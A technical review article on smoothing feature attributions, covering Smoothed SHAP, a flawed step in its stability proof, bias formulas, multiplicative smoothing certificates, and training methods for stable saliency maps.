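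*Local Spatial TreeSHAP* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) studied how 779 Beijing communities coped with the extreme rainstorm of July 2023. The method fits a separate random forest around each community, giving nearby places more weight, and uses the same geographic weights to make the SHAP reference distribution local. Two communities with identical features can therefore get different attributions. By a standard measure of spatial correlation, the SHAP values were on average 66.2% less similar between neighbouring places than the features were. Zhao and colleagues read this as evidence that the causes of resilience vary locally. Some of the drop may come from the method, because a local baseline subtracts what neighbouring places have in common, just as it removed the trend from the rippled function.

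### Why the average is stable

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues state a theorem for Smoothed SHAP with the kernel above. If the model's output is bounded, the smoothed value is Lipschitz around every input, and the upper bound on its Lipschitz constant falls as the bandwidth grows. This bound goes to infinity as the bandwidth shrinks to zero.

The smoothed value is indeed Lipschitz, but the proof in their supplement is faulty. For two inputs $y$ and $z$ a distance $\delta$ apart, it claims that the triangle inequality gives

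$$\|x_i - z\|^2 \le \|x_i - y\|^2 + \delta^2.$$

The triangle inequality holds for distances but not for squared distances. With $x_i = 0$, $y = 1$ and $z = 2$, the left side is 4 and the right side is 2.

The error matters because the next steps of the proof would imply that Smoothed SHAP is the same for every input. They limit the change in the smoothed value to its size times $1 - e^{-2\delta^2/\sigma^2}$, which is at most $2\delta^2/\sigma^2$. If we divide the path from $y$ to $z$ into 1,000 equal segments, the limit for each segment is a millionth of the original one, so the limit for the whole path is a thousandth of it. Using more segments brings the limit on the total change as close to zero as desired.

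A direct derivation avoids the problem. Let $w_i$ be the weights after normalisation, so that they sum to 1, and let $\bar x = \sum_i w_i x_i$ be the weighted average position of the data points. Differentiating the weights gives

$$\nabla w_i(x) = \frac{2}{\sigma^2}\, w_i\,(x_i - \bar x).$$

A small move of the input raises the weights of the points that lie in that direction from $\bar x$ and lowers the others. The Shapley values of the data points stay fixed, so the slope of the average is

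$$\nabla \hat\phi_j^{\,\mathrm{smtd}}(x) = \frac{2}{\sigma^2}\sum_i w_i\,\hat\phi_j(x_i)\,(x_i - \bar x) = \frac{2}{\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}_w\bigl(\hat\phi_j, X\bigr),$$

which is $2/\sigma^2$ times the weighted covariance between the points' Shapley values and their positions. The smoothed value changes quickly where points on one side have much higher values than points on the other.

A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and numbers that lie within an interval have a standard deviation of at most half its length. Let $R$ be the range of the feature's Shapley values across the data and $D$ the largest distance between two data points. In any direction the covariance is then at most $(R/2)(D/2)$, and so

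$$\|\nabla \hat\phi_j^{\,\mathrm{smtd}}(x)\| \le \frac{R\,D}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The example places three people along a line, with $R = 0.9$ and $D = 1$. The bound is 1.8 for $\sigma = 0.5$, 0.45 for $\sigma = 1$ and 0.11 for $\sigma = 2$. The actual slopes at the applicant's position are 0.61, 0.27 and 0.07.

The derivation applies to tree ensembles because it doesn't require a continuous model. But $R$ must be the range of the Shapley values, which can be large even when predictions on the data points are bounded. For example, if features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every data point, the model $f = x_1 - x_2$ predicts zero for everyone. But with a marginal reference, the Shapley value of $x_1$ is $x_1$ minus its average, which varies from person to person.

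The bound also does not imply that smoothed values are steadier than ordinary ones. For the model $f(x) = x$ and a dataset with only two points, at 0 and 1, the ordinary Shapley value rises by 1 per unit of $x$. Halfway between the points, the smoothed value rises by $1/(2\sigma^2)$ per unit, which is exactly the bound. With $\sigma = 0.2$ this slope is 12.5, because the average switches abruptly from one point's value to the other's. Smoothing can therefore make the values less stable when the bandwidth is narrow compared with the gaps in the data. Users can check for this with the covariance formula, which gives the slope at any input without further queries to the model.

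### How far the average moves from the original

The supplement also treats the smoothed value as an estimate of the ordinary Shapley value at $x$ and borrows a formula for its bias from the theory of kernel regression. With one bandwidth for all features and the kernel above, the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{Bias} \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{4}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H_{\phi_j}(x),$$

where $H_{\phi_j}$ is the Hessian of the Shapley value as a function of the input, and $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up its diagonal entries, the second derivatives along each feature.

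The bias depends on how sharply the values curve. On a straight slope, higher values on one side balance lower values on the other. At a peak, all the neighbours are lower, so the average comes out too low, and in a trough it comes out too high. Attributions that rise and fall rapidly have many sharp peaks and troughs, so smoothing changes them most, and these are the cases that motivated the method. For the rippled function, the second derivative of the Shapley value reaches 500 in magnitude. At the top of a ripple, with $\sigma = 0.01$, the formula predicts a drop of 0.0125, close to the actual drop of 0.0111.

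The supplement's formula leaves out the effect of unevenly spread data. Tosatto, Akrour and Peters (2020), in *An Upper Bound of the Bias of Nadaraya–Watson Kernel Regression*, give the classic result, which Rosenblatt derived in 1969 for a single feature. In the notation used here, with $p$ for the density of the data, it is

$$\mathrm{Bias} \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{2}\,\phi''(x) + \frac{\phi'(x)\,p'(x)}{p(x)}\right).$$

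The second term appears because more neighbours lie on the side where the data are denser, and they pull the average towards their own values. It can matter even when there is no curvature. For the model $f(x) = x$ with standard normal data, the Shapley value at $x = 2$ is 2. The Hessian formula predicts no bias here, but with $\sigma = 1$ and unlimited data the smoothed value is 1.33, since most of the neighbours lie closer to zero.

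Rosenblatt's formula predicts a bias of $-1$ in this case, while the true bias is $-0.67$. Tosatto and colleagues stress that the formula is accurate only for small bandwidths. In their simulations, it was often closer to the true bias than their upper bound was, but it was sometimes far off, particularly at sharp bends and near the edges of the data. Their bound holds for any bandwidth of a Gaussian kernel, in the limit of unlimited data.

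Both approximations fail for tree ensembles, whose Shapley values are constant between jumps. The derivatives are zero in these flat regions, so the formulas predict no bias, even if the kernel reaches across a jump and mixes in very different values. The bound of Tosatto and colleagues can still apply inside a flat region because it allows jumps elsewhere, but its constant grows as the nearest jump gets closer.

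### The adult-income case

The person mentioned earlier is a 42-year-old from a dataset on adult incomes. Their Shapley values were positive for age and negative for education, while the averages for similar people had the opposite signs. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues chose this person because the model did badly, giving a probability of 0.09 that the person had a high income, which was true. Smoothing reversed both signs once the bandwidth exceeded about one standard deviation of each feature.

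They take the reversal as a sign that the Shapley values are locally unstable, but the density of the data could produce the same pattern even in a stable model. Suppose a linear model adds 0.01 for every year of age and the average age in the population is 38. A 42-year-old then gets an attribution for age of $+0.04$. The supplement describes the real person as never married, and people who have never married tend to be young. If the weighted average age of similar people is 33, the smoothed attribution is $-0.05$, so the sign flips even though a linear model has no instability.

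A user would have to look at the individual values behind the average to tell the two causes apart. The model is unstable if positive and negative values alternate among people of nearly the same age, but not if the values rise steadily with age and the neighbours happen to be younger.

### Tests on digits and tables

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues used the local Lipschitz estimate of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola to measure stability on 100 test images of handwritten digits. They computed the attributions with DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks. They chose the bandwidth to keep the largest single weight in the average below a cap of 0.85, 0.8 or 0.75, where a lower cap means more smoothing. Smoothing reduced the Lipschitz estimates considerably, and more smoothing reduced the highest ones further, although the attribution maps looked almost the same.

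This result follows partly from the formula, which uses the same stored attributions for an image and its slightly altered copy and changes only the weights. The estimate therefore reflects the kernel more than the network's response to the alteration. If the calculation also includes the explained image's own attribution, some of the network's instability returns in proportion to that image's weight.

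The digit maps also show how averaging can bring in content from other images. For several images of an 8, only Smoothed SHAP marked the lower left corner as evidence against an 8. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues infer that at least one neighbouring image had a strong negative attribution there. They count this as additional insight, but a reader who takes the map as an explanation of the individual image would be mistaken. They also used the maps to choose which pixels to erase to turn an 8 into a 3. Erasing pixels according to the smoothed maps changed the network's output less than using the ordinary maps, and they think this is because smoothing loses information.

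On tabular data, they took the 20% of features with the largest attributions, replaced them with averages, retrained the model and recorded how much its performance changed. A larger change suggests that the attributions identified features that matter. Smoothed SHAP produced a larger change than ordinary SHAP in four of six comparisons and a smaller one in the other two, on adult incomes and Boston house prices. The table lacks error bars, which would make the four larger changes easier to interpret.

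In a further experiment, smoothed values came closest to the true Shapley values at bandwidths of 0.03 for bike rentals and house prices, 0.08 for adult incomes, 0.1 for digits and zero for a small dataset of iris flowers. None of the improvements over unsmoothed values was significant. The signs in the adult-income case reversed at a bandwidth more than ten times that dataset's best. At such bandwidths, Smoothed SHAP is a poor estimate of the person's own Shapley value and makes sense only as a description of a group.

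### Inputs measured with error

The average in Smoothed SHAP can be read as the attribution the user actually wanted. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues describe a model that predicts an adult's fitness from body weight and other features. Bathroom scales can be inaccurate and weight varies during the day, so the recorded weight is only an approximate measurement. The person may therefore care more about the attribution for a range of plausible weights than for the recorded one.

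Under this reading, the measurement error determines the bandwidth. If the error is normally distributed with standard deviation $\tau$, the probability of recording $x$ when the true value is $x'$ is proportional to $\exp(-(x - x')^2/2\tau^2)$, which matches the kernel when $\sigma = \sqrt2\,\tau$. For scales with a typical error of 1 kg, the right bandwidth is about 1.4 kg. The kernel weights combine with the density of the data as in Bayes' rule, so the smoothed value is the expected Shapley value given the measurement. The pull towards denser regions was a bias under the previous reading but is correct here, because an extreme measurement is more likely to contain an error in the extreme direction. This reading assumes that the data points themselves were measured accurately.

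In three tests, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues hid or disturbed one feature and compared the estimated Shapley values with those for the true inputs. They averaged only over data points that matched on the other features.

| Test | Squared error, SHAP | Squared error, Smoothed SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals, daily instead of hourly humidity | 291.9 | 287.8 |
| Bike rentals, humidity with added noise | 195.0 | 190.7 |
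| Adult incomes, age group instead of age | 0.0037 | 0.0030 |

The error fell by 1.4%, 2.2% and about 19%. The first two reductions are tiny, though larger than the standard errors. The largest came with the crudest measurement, which put everyone between 30 and 50 in the same group.

The model used the person's recorded weight, and the ordinary Shapley value explains the prediction for that weight. The smoothed value doesn't explain the decision the person received, even with a perfect error model.

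### Choosing the bandwidths

Since some features vary more than others, each can have its own bandwidth. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest a bandwidth near zero for features that don't fluctuate, such as age or season, and a positive one for body weight, temperature or wind speed. With an infinite bandwidth, the feature's value has no effect on the weights, as if it were unknown. If all bandwidths are infinite, the result is the average Shapley value over the dataset. For a linear model, that average is zero for every feature because positive and negative values cancel. Very wide bandwidths can therefore make an important feature look irrelevant.

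Bandwidths near zero can leave too few neighbours. Few people match an applicant exactly on several features, and the average then includes only one or two people. According to a formula in the supplement, the variance of the smoothed value is inversely proportional to the number of data points times the product of all the bandwidths. With the 11 features of the adult-income data, halving every bandwidth multiplies the variance by $2^{11} = 2{,}048$.

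Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend plotting the smoothed attribution against the bandwidth rather than choosing a single bandwidth. This takes little extra computation once the Shapley values are available. In the three-person example, the curve would start at $-0.4$, cross zero at a bandwidth of 0.96 and level off at 0.13. A user could rely on the negative sign if they knew that the plausible bandwidths end at 0.5, but not if they couldn't rule out a bandwidth of 2. The curve can also change direction. For one house in the Boston data, the smoothed attribution of the local pupil–teacher ratio first fell and then rose as the neighbourhood widened.

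### Distance when there are many features

The method needs a sensible measure of how close data points are, and straight-line distance becomes less useful as the number of features grows. If the features are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance between two random points has a standard deviation equal to 100% of its average with 2 features, 43% with 11 and only 5% with 784, the number of pixels in a digit image. With 784 features, almost all pairs are about 40 units apart. A bandwidth of 40 then gives nearly equal weights to all the data, while a bandwidth of 5 gives one point about 24 times the weight of another if its squared distance is one standard deviation smaller. Pixels in real images are far from independent, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

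Ghalebikesabi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest comparing histograms of the data with and without the weights before drawing conclusions. They also mention distances derived from random forests, which can reflect the features that matter for prediction. But if such a distance depends on which leaves of the trees two inputs share, the weights jump when the input crosses a cut-off. The stability bound would then no longer be guaranteed, because its derivation assumes that the weights change smoothly.

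### Recent methods that keep the spread

An average does not show whether the neighbours have similar Shapley values. In the three-person example, values of $-0.4$, 0.3 and 0.5 gave nearly the same average at $\sigma = 1$ as three values of 0.01 would have. Several methods from 2026 report more than the average.

*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) gives a range for each Shapley value of a decision tree or random forest. It uses the imprecise Dirichlet model, which replaces a single estimated probability with an interval. If the range for a Shapley value includes zero, its sign is uncertain. These ranges reflect imprecision in the tree model's own estimates, whereas smoothed SHAP varies the input.

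The explanation cards of Günther and colleagues are closer to Smoothed SHAP. For each feature, a card plots the SHAP values of the patients in a box around the patient being explained and fits a curve through them. Her 50 nearest neighbours define the box. The curve is a local average, but the card also shows the individual points. Two dotted lines show the largest and smallest changes in prediction when only that feature changes for any of these patients. If the lines are far apart, the curve doesn't describe how the model responds to the feature.

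Günther and colleagues also prove when such curves are a good summary. Suppose that, for each of the $d$ features, the SHAP values of patients in the box with the same value of that feature have a variance of at most $\varepsilon$ on average. The sum of the averaged curves then reproduces the model within the box with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$. With five features and a remaining standard deviation of 0.02 for each, the typical error is at most 0.1. Readers therefore need the spread to judge the average, but Smoothed SHAP leaves it out.

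Selbæk and Hammer tested averaged curves across whole datasets. They divided each feature into 20 bins, averaged the SHAP values in each bin, added up the resulting curves and measured how well the sum predicted the model's output on unseen data. SHAP did best of the four explanation methods they compared on 13 real datasets with dependent features. As a control, they applied the same binning directly to the model's predictions, which did worse than every explanation method. The averaged Shapley values thus kept information about the separate features that the averaged predictions lacked. They used 20 bins throughout, so the test doesn't show how quickly that information disappears as the averaging gets coarser.

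## Smoothing the model before explaining it

SmoothGrad and Smoothed SHAP average a model's explanations without changing its predictions. A user can also average the predictions first, then explain the averaged model $f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x+\varepsilon)]$ instead of $f$.

For a Lipschitz model, smoothing before or after taking the gradient gives the same result, because the average of the gradients is the gradient of the smoothed model $f_\sigma$. With other explainers, the order can change the result.

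LIME and SHAP use only a model's outputs, so they can query $f_\sigma$ instead of $f$ without any change to their code. However, smoothing takes more computation. If each averaged prediction uses 100 noisy copies of an input, a LIME explanation fitted to 5,000 altered inputs requires 500,000 outputs from the original model.

### A small test on house prices

In *Want robust explanations?* (2022), a short workshop paper, Jobson tried smoothing a model before explaining it with LIME. Jobson suspected that LIME's explanations vary because the model's predictions are jagged, rather than because of LIME itself. The model was a random forest with default settings, trained on the Boston house-price data with 12 features, and each explanation could use only three of them. Jobson averaged every prediction over 100 copies of the input, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to each feature.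 Jobson measured instability with a variant of the local Lipschitz estimate, which takes each record's largest ratio over all other records, near or far, and averages these maxima. Smoothing lowered the score from 2.78 to 2.60, about 6%.

Jobson calls the experiments preliminary but the improvement substantial. One dataset at one noise level, with no error bars, is weak evidence of a substantial improvement. Two LIME runs without smoothing would also give different scores, and the paper doesn't report by how much. It also doesn't give the units of the noise. In the raw Boston data, the concentration of nitric oxides has a standard deviation of about 0.12 and the property-tax rate one of about 170, so noise of 0.1 in those units would heavily distort the first but barely affect the second.

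If Jobson had first scaled the features to a standard deviation of 1, theory would predict that smoothing has a small effect. C-LIME returns a gradient averaged over copies of the input with spread $\tau$. Averaging the model with noise $\sigma$ beforehand changes that spread to $\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$, which is 1.005 when $\tau = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. LIME for tabular data also draws copies about as widely as the data spread, so it already averages out most of what such narrow noise could remove. Smoothing the model also doesn't remove the jumps at LIME's bin edges, which Jobson mentions as another possible cause of instability. A sharper test would turn the bins off, use a narrow kernel and reuse the same random draws.

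### When the order matters

For Shapley values, the two orders differ in what happens to the absent features. Averaging explanations over noisy copies of $x$ gives a coalition $S$ the payoff on the left below, and explaining the averaged model gives the one on the right:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S + \varepsilon_S,\; X^*_{\bar S})\bigr] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S + \varepsilon_S,\; X^*_{\bar S} + \varepsilon_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

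The left-hand average adds noise only to the applicant's own values, while the right-hand average also adds noise to the background values that stand in for absent features.

Averaging the model over noise can reverse the sign of an attribution. Suppose the lender's model outputs 1 for incomes of at least 50,000 dollars and 0 otherwise, and the noise is 1,000 dollars. An applicant earns 51,000 dollars, and the reference is a single person who earns 50,500. The model approves both, so the ordinary Shapley value of income is 0. The averaged model gives the applicant 0.84 and the reference person 0.69.

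- Averaging the explanations gives $0.84 - 1 = -0.16$.
- Explaining the averaged model gives $0.84 - 0.69 = +0.15$.

The applicant earns more than the reference person, but her income counts against her in the first attribution because her smoothed prediction is compared with the reference person's unsmoothed one.

The discrepancy almost disappears when the reference distribution is wide. For example, if incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100,000 dollars, the average output is one half with or without the noise. It is most serious for explainers that compare the input with a single reference, such as a black image, or with a narrow group. A user who prefers to average explanations can remove the discrepancy by adding the same noise to the reference data. The two payoffs are then equal if the reference is marginal and the noise on each feature is independent.

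If we average over real neighbours instead of noisy copies, explaining the smoothed model can give completely different attributions from smoothing the explanations. In the earlier example, two features are equal in every record and the model is $f = x_1 - x_2$. The model predicts zero for every record, so a weighted average of neighbouring predictions is zero everywhere, and so are its Shapley values. Smoothed SHAP gives $x_1$ the local average of $x_1$ minus its overall average, and gives $x_2$ the negative of that. The model's output would change if someone changed one feature without the other, but averages over real records don't show this because the two features are always equal in them.

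### Why an averaged model has steadier attributions

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* proves that if a model's output can jump after an arbitrarily small change in the input, any explanation that tracks the model's local behaviour must be unstable too. It concludes that one must either smooth the model or settle for a weaker notion of stability, for example by measuring it only away from the jumps.

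Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that a model's robustness determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model's explanations are already robust. They also prove that composing a non-robust model with a kernel, which here means averaging it with kernel weights, makes its explanations strictly more robust. They argue that an explanation can become less faithful as it becomes more robust, and prove that this happens for SmoothGrad. Experiments with six explainers and four network architectures support the theory.

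The effect on Shapley values can be worked out directly for a model with outputs between 0 and 1. The argument from overlapping bell curves, applied to outputs instead of gradients, gives for two inputs $x$ and $y$

$$|f_\sigma(x) - f_\sigma(y)| \le \frac{\|x-y\|}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\frac{\|x-y\|}{\sigma}.$$

The bound holds even if the original model is discontinuous, so it covers tree ensembles. Putting $L = 0.4/\sigma$ into Lin and colleagues' limit of $2\sqrt{d}\,L$ for Shapley values with a marginal reference gives a limit of $0.8\sqrt{d}/\sigma$ for the smoothed trees. The unsmoothed trees could not have such a guarantee.

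In the approval tree, two low-income applicants whose credit histories differed by one day, on either side of the cut-off, had attributions of $(-\tfrac18, -\tfrac18)$ and $(-\tfrac38, +\tfrac18)$. Averaging the model over noise of 100 days in credit history makes their chances of clearing that cut-off differ by only 0.004. If half the population still clears each cut-off on average, both applicants get attributions of about $(-\tfrac14, 0)$, and each attribution differs between them by about 0.001.

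Averaging doesn't help every model or every input. Averaging a linear model over symmetric noise leaves it unchanged, so its attributions are no more stable than before, and the strict improvement can hold only for models that the averaging changes. Averaging also spreads the instability at a jump to nearby inputs, so the lender's output becomes much more stable for the applicant at the cut-off but slightly less stable for applicants near it. At 49,000 dollars, an extra dollar made no difference to the original output, but it raises the averaged output by 0.00024.

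### Dropping features at random

*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) averages a classifier's predictions over copies of the input with randomly chosen features deleted, instead of copies with added noise. The researchers treat an explanation as a set of selected features, such as the quarter with the highest SHAP values, and keep only those features in the input. Their guarantee also concerns a different kind of stability, in which the predicted class stays the same when someone puts other features back.

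Unsmoothed models often fail this test. In one example, an image network called a Vision Transformer predicted "goldfish" from the patches of a photograph that SHAP ranked highest, but restoring one more patch changed the prediction to "axolotl". Checking every possible addition is infeasible because, with 16 of 64 patches selected, the remaining 48 can be added in $2^{48}$ combinations, or about 280 trillion.

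Multiplicative smoothing makes the check unnecessary for small additions. Let $s$ be a random string of ones and zeros that keeps each feature with probability $\lambda$, and let

$$\tilde f(x) = \mathbb{E}_s\bigl[f(x \odot s)\bigr],$$

where $x \odot s$ is the input with the dropped features set to zero. If $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ are two selections of features, then for the probability of any class

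$$|\tilde f(x \odot \alpha) - \tilde f(x \odot \alpha')| \le \lambda\,\|\alpha - \alpha'\|_1.$$

The right-hand side is $\lambda$ times the number of features by which the selections differ. The bound holds because adding one feature to a selection changes the input to $f$ only when the random mask keeps that feature, which happens with probability $\lambda$, and even then a probability can't change by more than 1.

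Suppose the selected features give the top class a probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$. Each added feature can lower $p_A$ by at most $\lambda$ and raise $p_B$ by at most $\lambda$, so the predicted class is safe for up to

$$r = \frac{p_A - p_B}{2\lambda}$$

additions. With $p_A = 0.8$, $p_B = 0.1$ and $\lambda = \tfrac14$, the radius is 1.4, which certifies one added feature. With the same probabilities and $\lambda = \tfrac18$ it is 2.8, which certifies two. A similar formula, with the probabilities for the full input, limits how many unselected features someone can remove from the full input without changing the class.

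Since $p_A - p_B$ can't exceed 1, no radius exceeds $1/(2\lambda)$, and a user must drop at least half the features to certify even one addition. The guarantee therefore depends on predictions made from very little of the image. With 64 patches, a quarter of them selected and $\lambda = \tfrac14$, the network receives four patches on average. Xue and colleagues found larger radii for removals than for additions, which they attribute to the network receiving more of the input and making more confident predictions.

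Adding Gaussian noise to the input would not give this guarantee, because it changes the values of features without hiding them. If the noise is added to the mask instead, a feature that should be absent gets a non-zero weight and partly reappears. With random deletion, the exact average is hard to compute if features are masked independently, since $n$ features have $2^n$ possible masks. But the proof depends only on each feature's own probability of being kept, so the masking need not be independent. Xue and colleagues therefore place the features at fixed positions on a circle, rotate the circle by one random amount, and keep the features that land in a section covering a share $\lambda$ of it. With 64 possible rotations, 64 runs of the network give the exact average, and they report good performance with as few as 16.

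They tested the method on two image networks and a language model. Accuracy fell as they dropped more features, most sharply for a ResNet-50 and less for the transformers. The certificates were conservative. When they searched 250 images for additions that would change the prediction, the explanations often withstood additions covering up to half the image, far beyond the certified radii.

### Certifying the original model by sampling

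The certificate applies to $\tilde f$, so it doesn't cover a deployed model that predicts from the full input in one pass. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a certificate for the original model, based on how often adding features changes the prediction rather than whether any addition can. The stability rate $\tau_r$ is the share of all additions of up to $r$ features that keep the class predicted from the selected features alone.

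A user can estimate this rate by trying random additions. To be within $\epsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1-\delta$ takes

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

trials, however many features there are. For an error of 0.1 and a confidence of 95%, that is 185 runs of the model. If the user only wants to confirm that at most a share $\epsilon$ of additions changes the class, and no trial does, then $\log\delta / \log(1-\epsilon)$ trials are enough. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ that is 29.

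The weaker guarantee can miss an obvious defect. Jin and colleagues divided photographs into 196 patches and selected 49, which leaves 10,879 ways to add up to two of the remaining 147. If adding one of those patches always changes the class, the stability rate is still 98.6%, because that patch appears in only 147 of the possible additions. A test of 29 random additions would miss it about two times in three. The rate also doesn't measure whether the selected features reproduce the prediction for the full image, because it compares each prediction with the one made from the selected features alone.

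For the image networks, selections by LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than those by gradient-based explainers, and all of them beat random selections. For the language model RoBERTa, the explainers' rates were harder to tell apart.

Jin and colleagues also found that smoothing can help even when it is too mild to give useful certificates under the older method. Keeping each feature with a probability of at least one half generally raised the stability rate while reducing accuracy only slightly, especially for ResNets. To explain this, they write a model's response to which features are present as a sum of terms, each of which contributes only when all the features in some set $T$ are present. If each feature is kept with probability $\lambda$, all the features in $T$ remain with probability $\lambda^{|T|}$, so averaging multiplies the term by that factor. With $\lambda = \tfrac12$,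 the effect of a single feature halves, while an interaction among five features keeps only 3% of its strength. The averaged model is therefore closer to additive, and adding a feature can change the prediction in fewer ways.

They use this to prove that smoothing multiplies an upper bound on the share of harmful additions by $\lambda$. At $\lambda = \tfrac12$, a guaranteed stability rate of 80% would rise to 90%. But the theorem uses the same distance to the decision boundary before and after smoothing, and smoothing can shrink that distance along with the model's responses. If it halves the distance in this example, the guarantee stays at 80%.

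### Replacing the kinks in a network

A user with access to a network's internals can smooth it without averaging. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) first attacked explanation maps by altering images almost imperceptibly so that each map matched a target of their choice, such as a picture of the words "this explanation was manipulated". They tested the attack on 100 images for each of six explainers. The network's classification never changed, and its outputs changed by about a thousandth.

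Their account of why this works is geometrical. All the inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it, like an arrow pointing straight out of a hillside. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the arrow a long way while the output stays the same. Let $n(x)$ be the gradient scaled to length 1. For two points $p$ and $q$ on one such surface, in a neighbourhood where the gradient doesn't come close to zero,

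$$\|n(p) - n(q)\| \le |\kappa_{\max}|\, d(p,q) \le \beta C\, d(p,q).$$

Here $\kappa_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature of the surface nearby, $d(p,q)$ is the distance measured along it, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. On a crumpled surface, $d(p,q)$ can be much larger than the straight-line distance between $p$ and $q$, so two inputs that look alike can have very different explanations.

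The factor $\beta$ comes from the network's units. A ReLU has a kink, where its curvature is infinite. Dombrowski and colleagues replace it with the softplus function

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\bigl(1 + e^{\beta z}\bigr),$$

whose slope rises gradually from 0 to 1. Its second derivative never exceeds $\beta/4$. A large $\beta$ gives nearly a ReLU and a small one a gentle bend. They keep the trained weights, swap the units only while computing the explanation, and find that a $\beta$ of around 1 works well.

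For a network with a single unit, this swap provably gives the same result as SmoothGrad with unlimited noisy copies and a particular bell-shaped noise distribution. If the unit's weights have length 1, then $\beta = 1$ corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about 1.8. The proof doesn't extend to deeper networks, but on those the two methods gave similar-looking maps and comparable protection against manipulation. The swap takes one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad typically takes 10 to 50.

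Softplus can change the network's outputs as well as smooth its kinks. With $\beta = 1$, a unit with an input of 0 outputs 0.69 instead of 0, and these differences accumulate through later layers. A user should at least compare the two networks' predictions before reading the map as an explanation of the original.

*NoiseGrad* (2021) also smooths a network only for explanation, by averaging over copies with noise added to their weights. For gradients, the result is again the gradient of an averaged model, in this case the average of the noisy copies. The amount of smoothing depends on the input. Suppose the 100 in the rippled function $x + 0.05\sin(100x)$ is a weight, and the noise added to it has a standard deviation of 10. The ripple then practically vanishes from the averaged slope at $x = 0.5$, but at $x = 0$ the averaged slope stays at 6.

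### Training for stable explanations

A developer can instead train a network to be smooth from the start. The best-known method is adversarial training, which searches for the small alteration to each training image that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the altered image. Subhash and colleagues read the literature as showing without exception that robust models have robust explanations, and they note that adversarially trained networks have robust explanations even when the explanations aren't smoothed.

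Later evidence is less consistent. *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* (2024) found that networks with more robust explanations did not have a flat explanation-based loss around an input, contrary to what one would expect from robust classifiers, whose classification loss is flat there. This finding led to a training method intended to change one kind of robustness while keeping the other.

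In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (March 2026), Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi found a drawback to adversarial training and tried to fix it. In an early layer of the network, they inserted a block that blurs the layer's internal maps with a Gaussian filter and adds the result to the unblurred maps. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with the filter. The table gives test accuracy and relative output stability for gradient maps. The stability measure compares the change in the explanation with the change in the network's outputs, and lower is better.

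| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, ImageNette (photographs) | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Output stability, Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Output stability, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Output stability, ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

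Adversarial training made this measure worse on all three datasets, and the Gaussian filter recovered some of the loss, though almost none on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training still scored best in every row, but in a further test on ImageNette, a mean or median filter beat it. Part of the apparent harm may come from the measure itself, because adversarial training trains a network to change its outputs less when its inputs change, and the same change in the explanation counts for more when the outputs change less.

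When Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the images and compared the maps directly, the order reversed. Ordinary networks had the least stable maps, adversarially trained ones did better, and the filter helped further. Some of the filter's effect may be built in, because the gradient passes back through the same blur as the forward signal, which spreads it over neighbouring pixels and makes the map look more coherent.

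Accuracy fell sharply, particularly on ImageNette, where the network with the filter lost almost 30 percentage points. These networks are steadier than ordinary ones but still not very robust, since the one with the filter classified only 13.5% of attacked images correctly.

Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision rated the maps from 1 to 5. The average rating for whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 with ordinary training, 2.99 with adversarial training and 3.33 with the filter. The averages for whether the map made them trust the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. The filter raised trust only slightly over adversarial training, and trust stayed close to the middle of the scale. Clearer maps may also lead people to trust the network more than its lower accuracy justifies.

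Adversarial training is slow, because every step includes a search. Chen, Guo and colleagues, in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (2024), avoid the search and aim directly at what readers look at, the few top-ranked features. They point out that a small change in an attribution, measured as a distance, can alter the top three features while a larger one leaves them in place. If $g_i$ is the gradient for feature $i$, with features in descending order, their method R2ET minimises

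$$\text{prediction error} \;-\; a\sum_{i \le k}\sum_{j > k}(g_i - g_j) \;+\; b\,\|H\|.$$

The second term widens the gaps between the top $k$ features and the rest, and the third keeps the Hessian $H$ small, so that gradients change slowly. The constants $a$ and $b$ set the strengths of these two terms. Chen and colleagues prove that two features keep their order as long as the input moves no farther than a certain radius, which is the gap between their gradients divided by the fastest rate at which that gap can change nearby. For example, a gap of 0.2 and a rate of 4 per unit guarantee the order within a distance of 0.05. Unlike astuteness, this radius doesn't grow when a developer rescales the model's outputs, because the gap and the rate change by the same factor.

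The method adds two backward passes through the network per training step, compared with about 40 rounds of search in typical adversarial training. In experiments on several types of data, it kept rankings more stable under attack than competing training methods. But the training changes which features the network relies on and how heavily, so the stable ranking describes a different model from the one the developer would otherwise have built.

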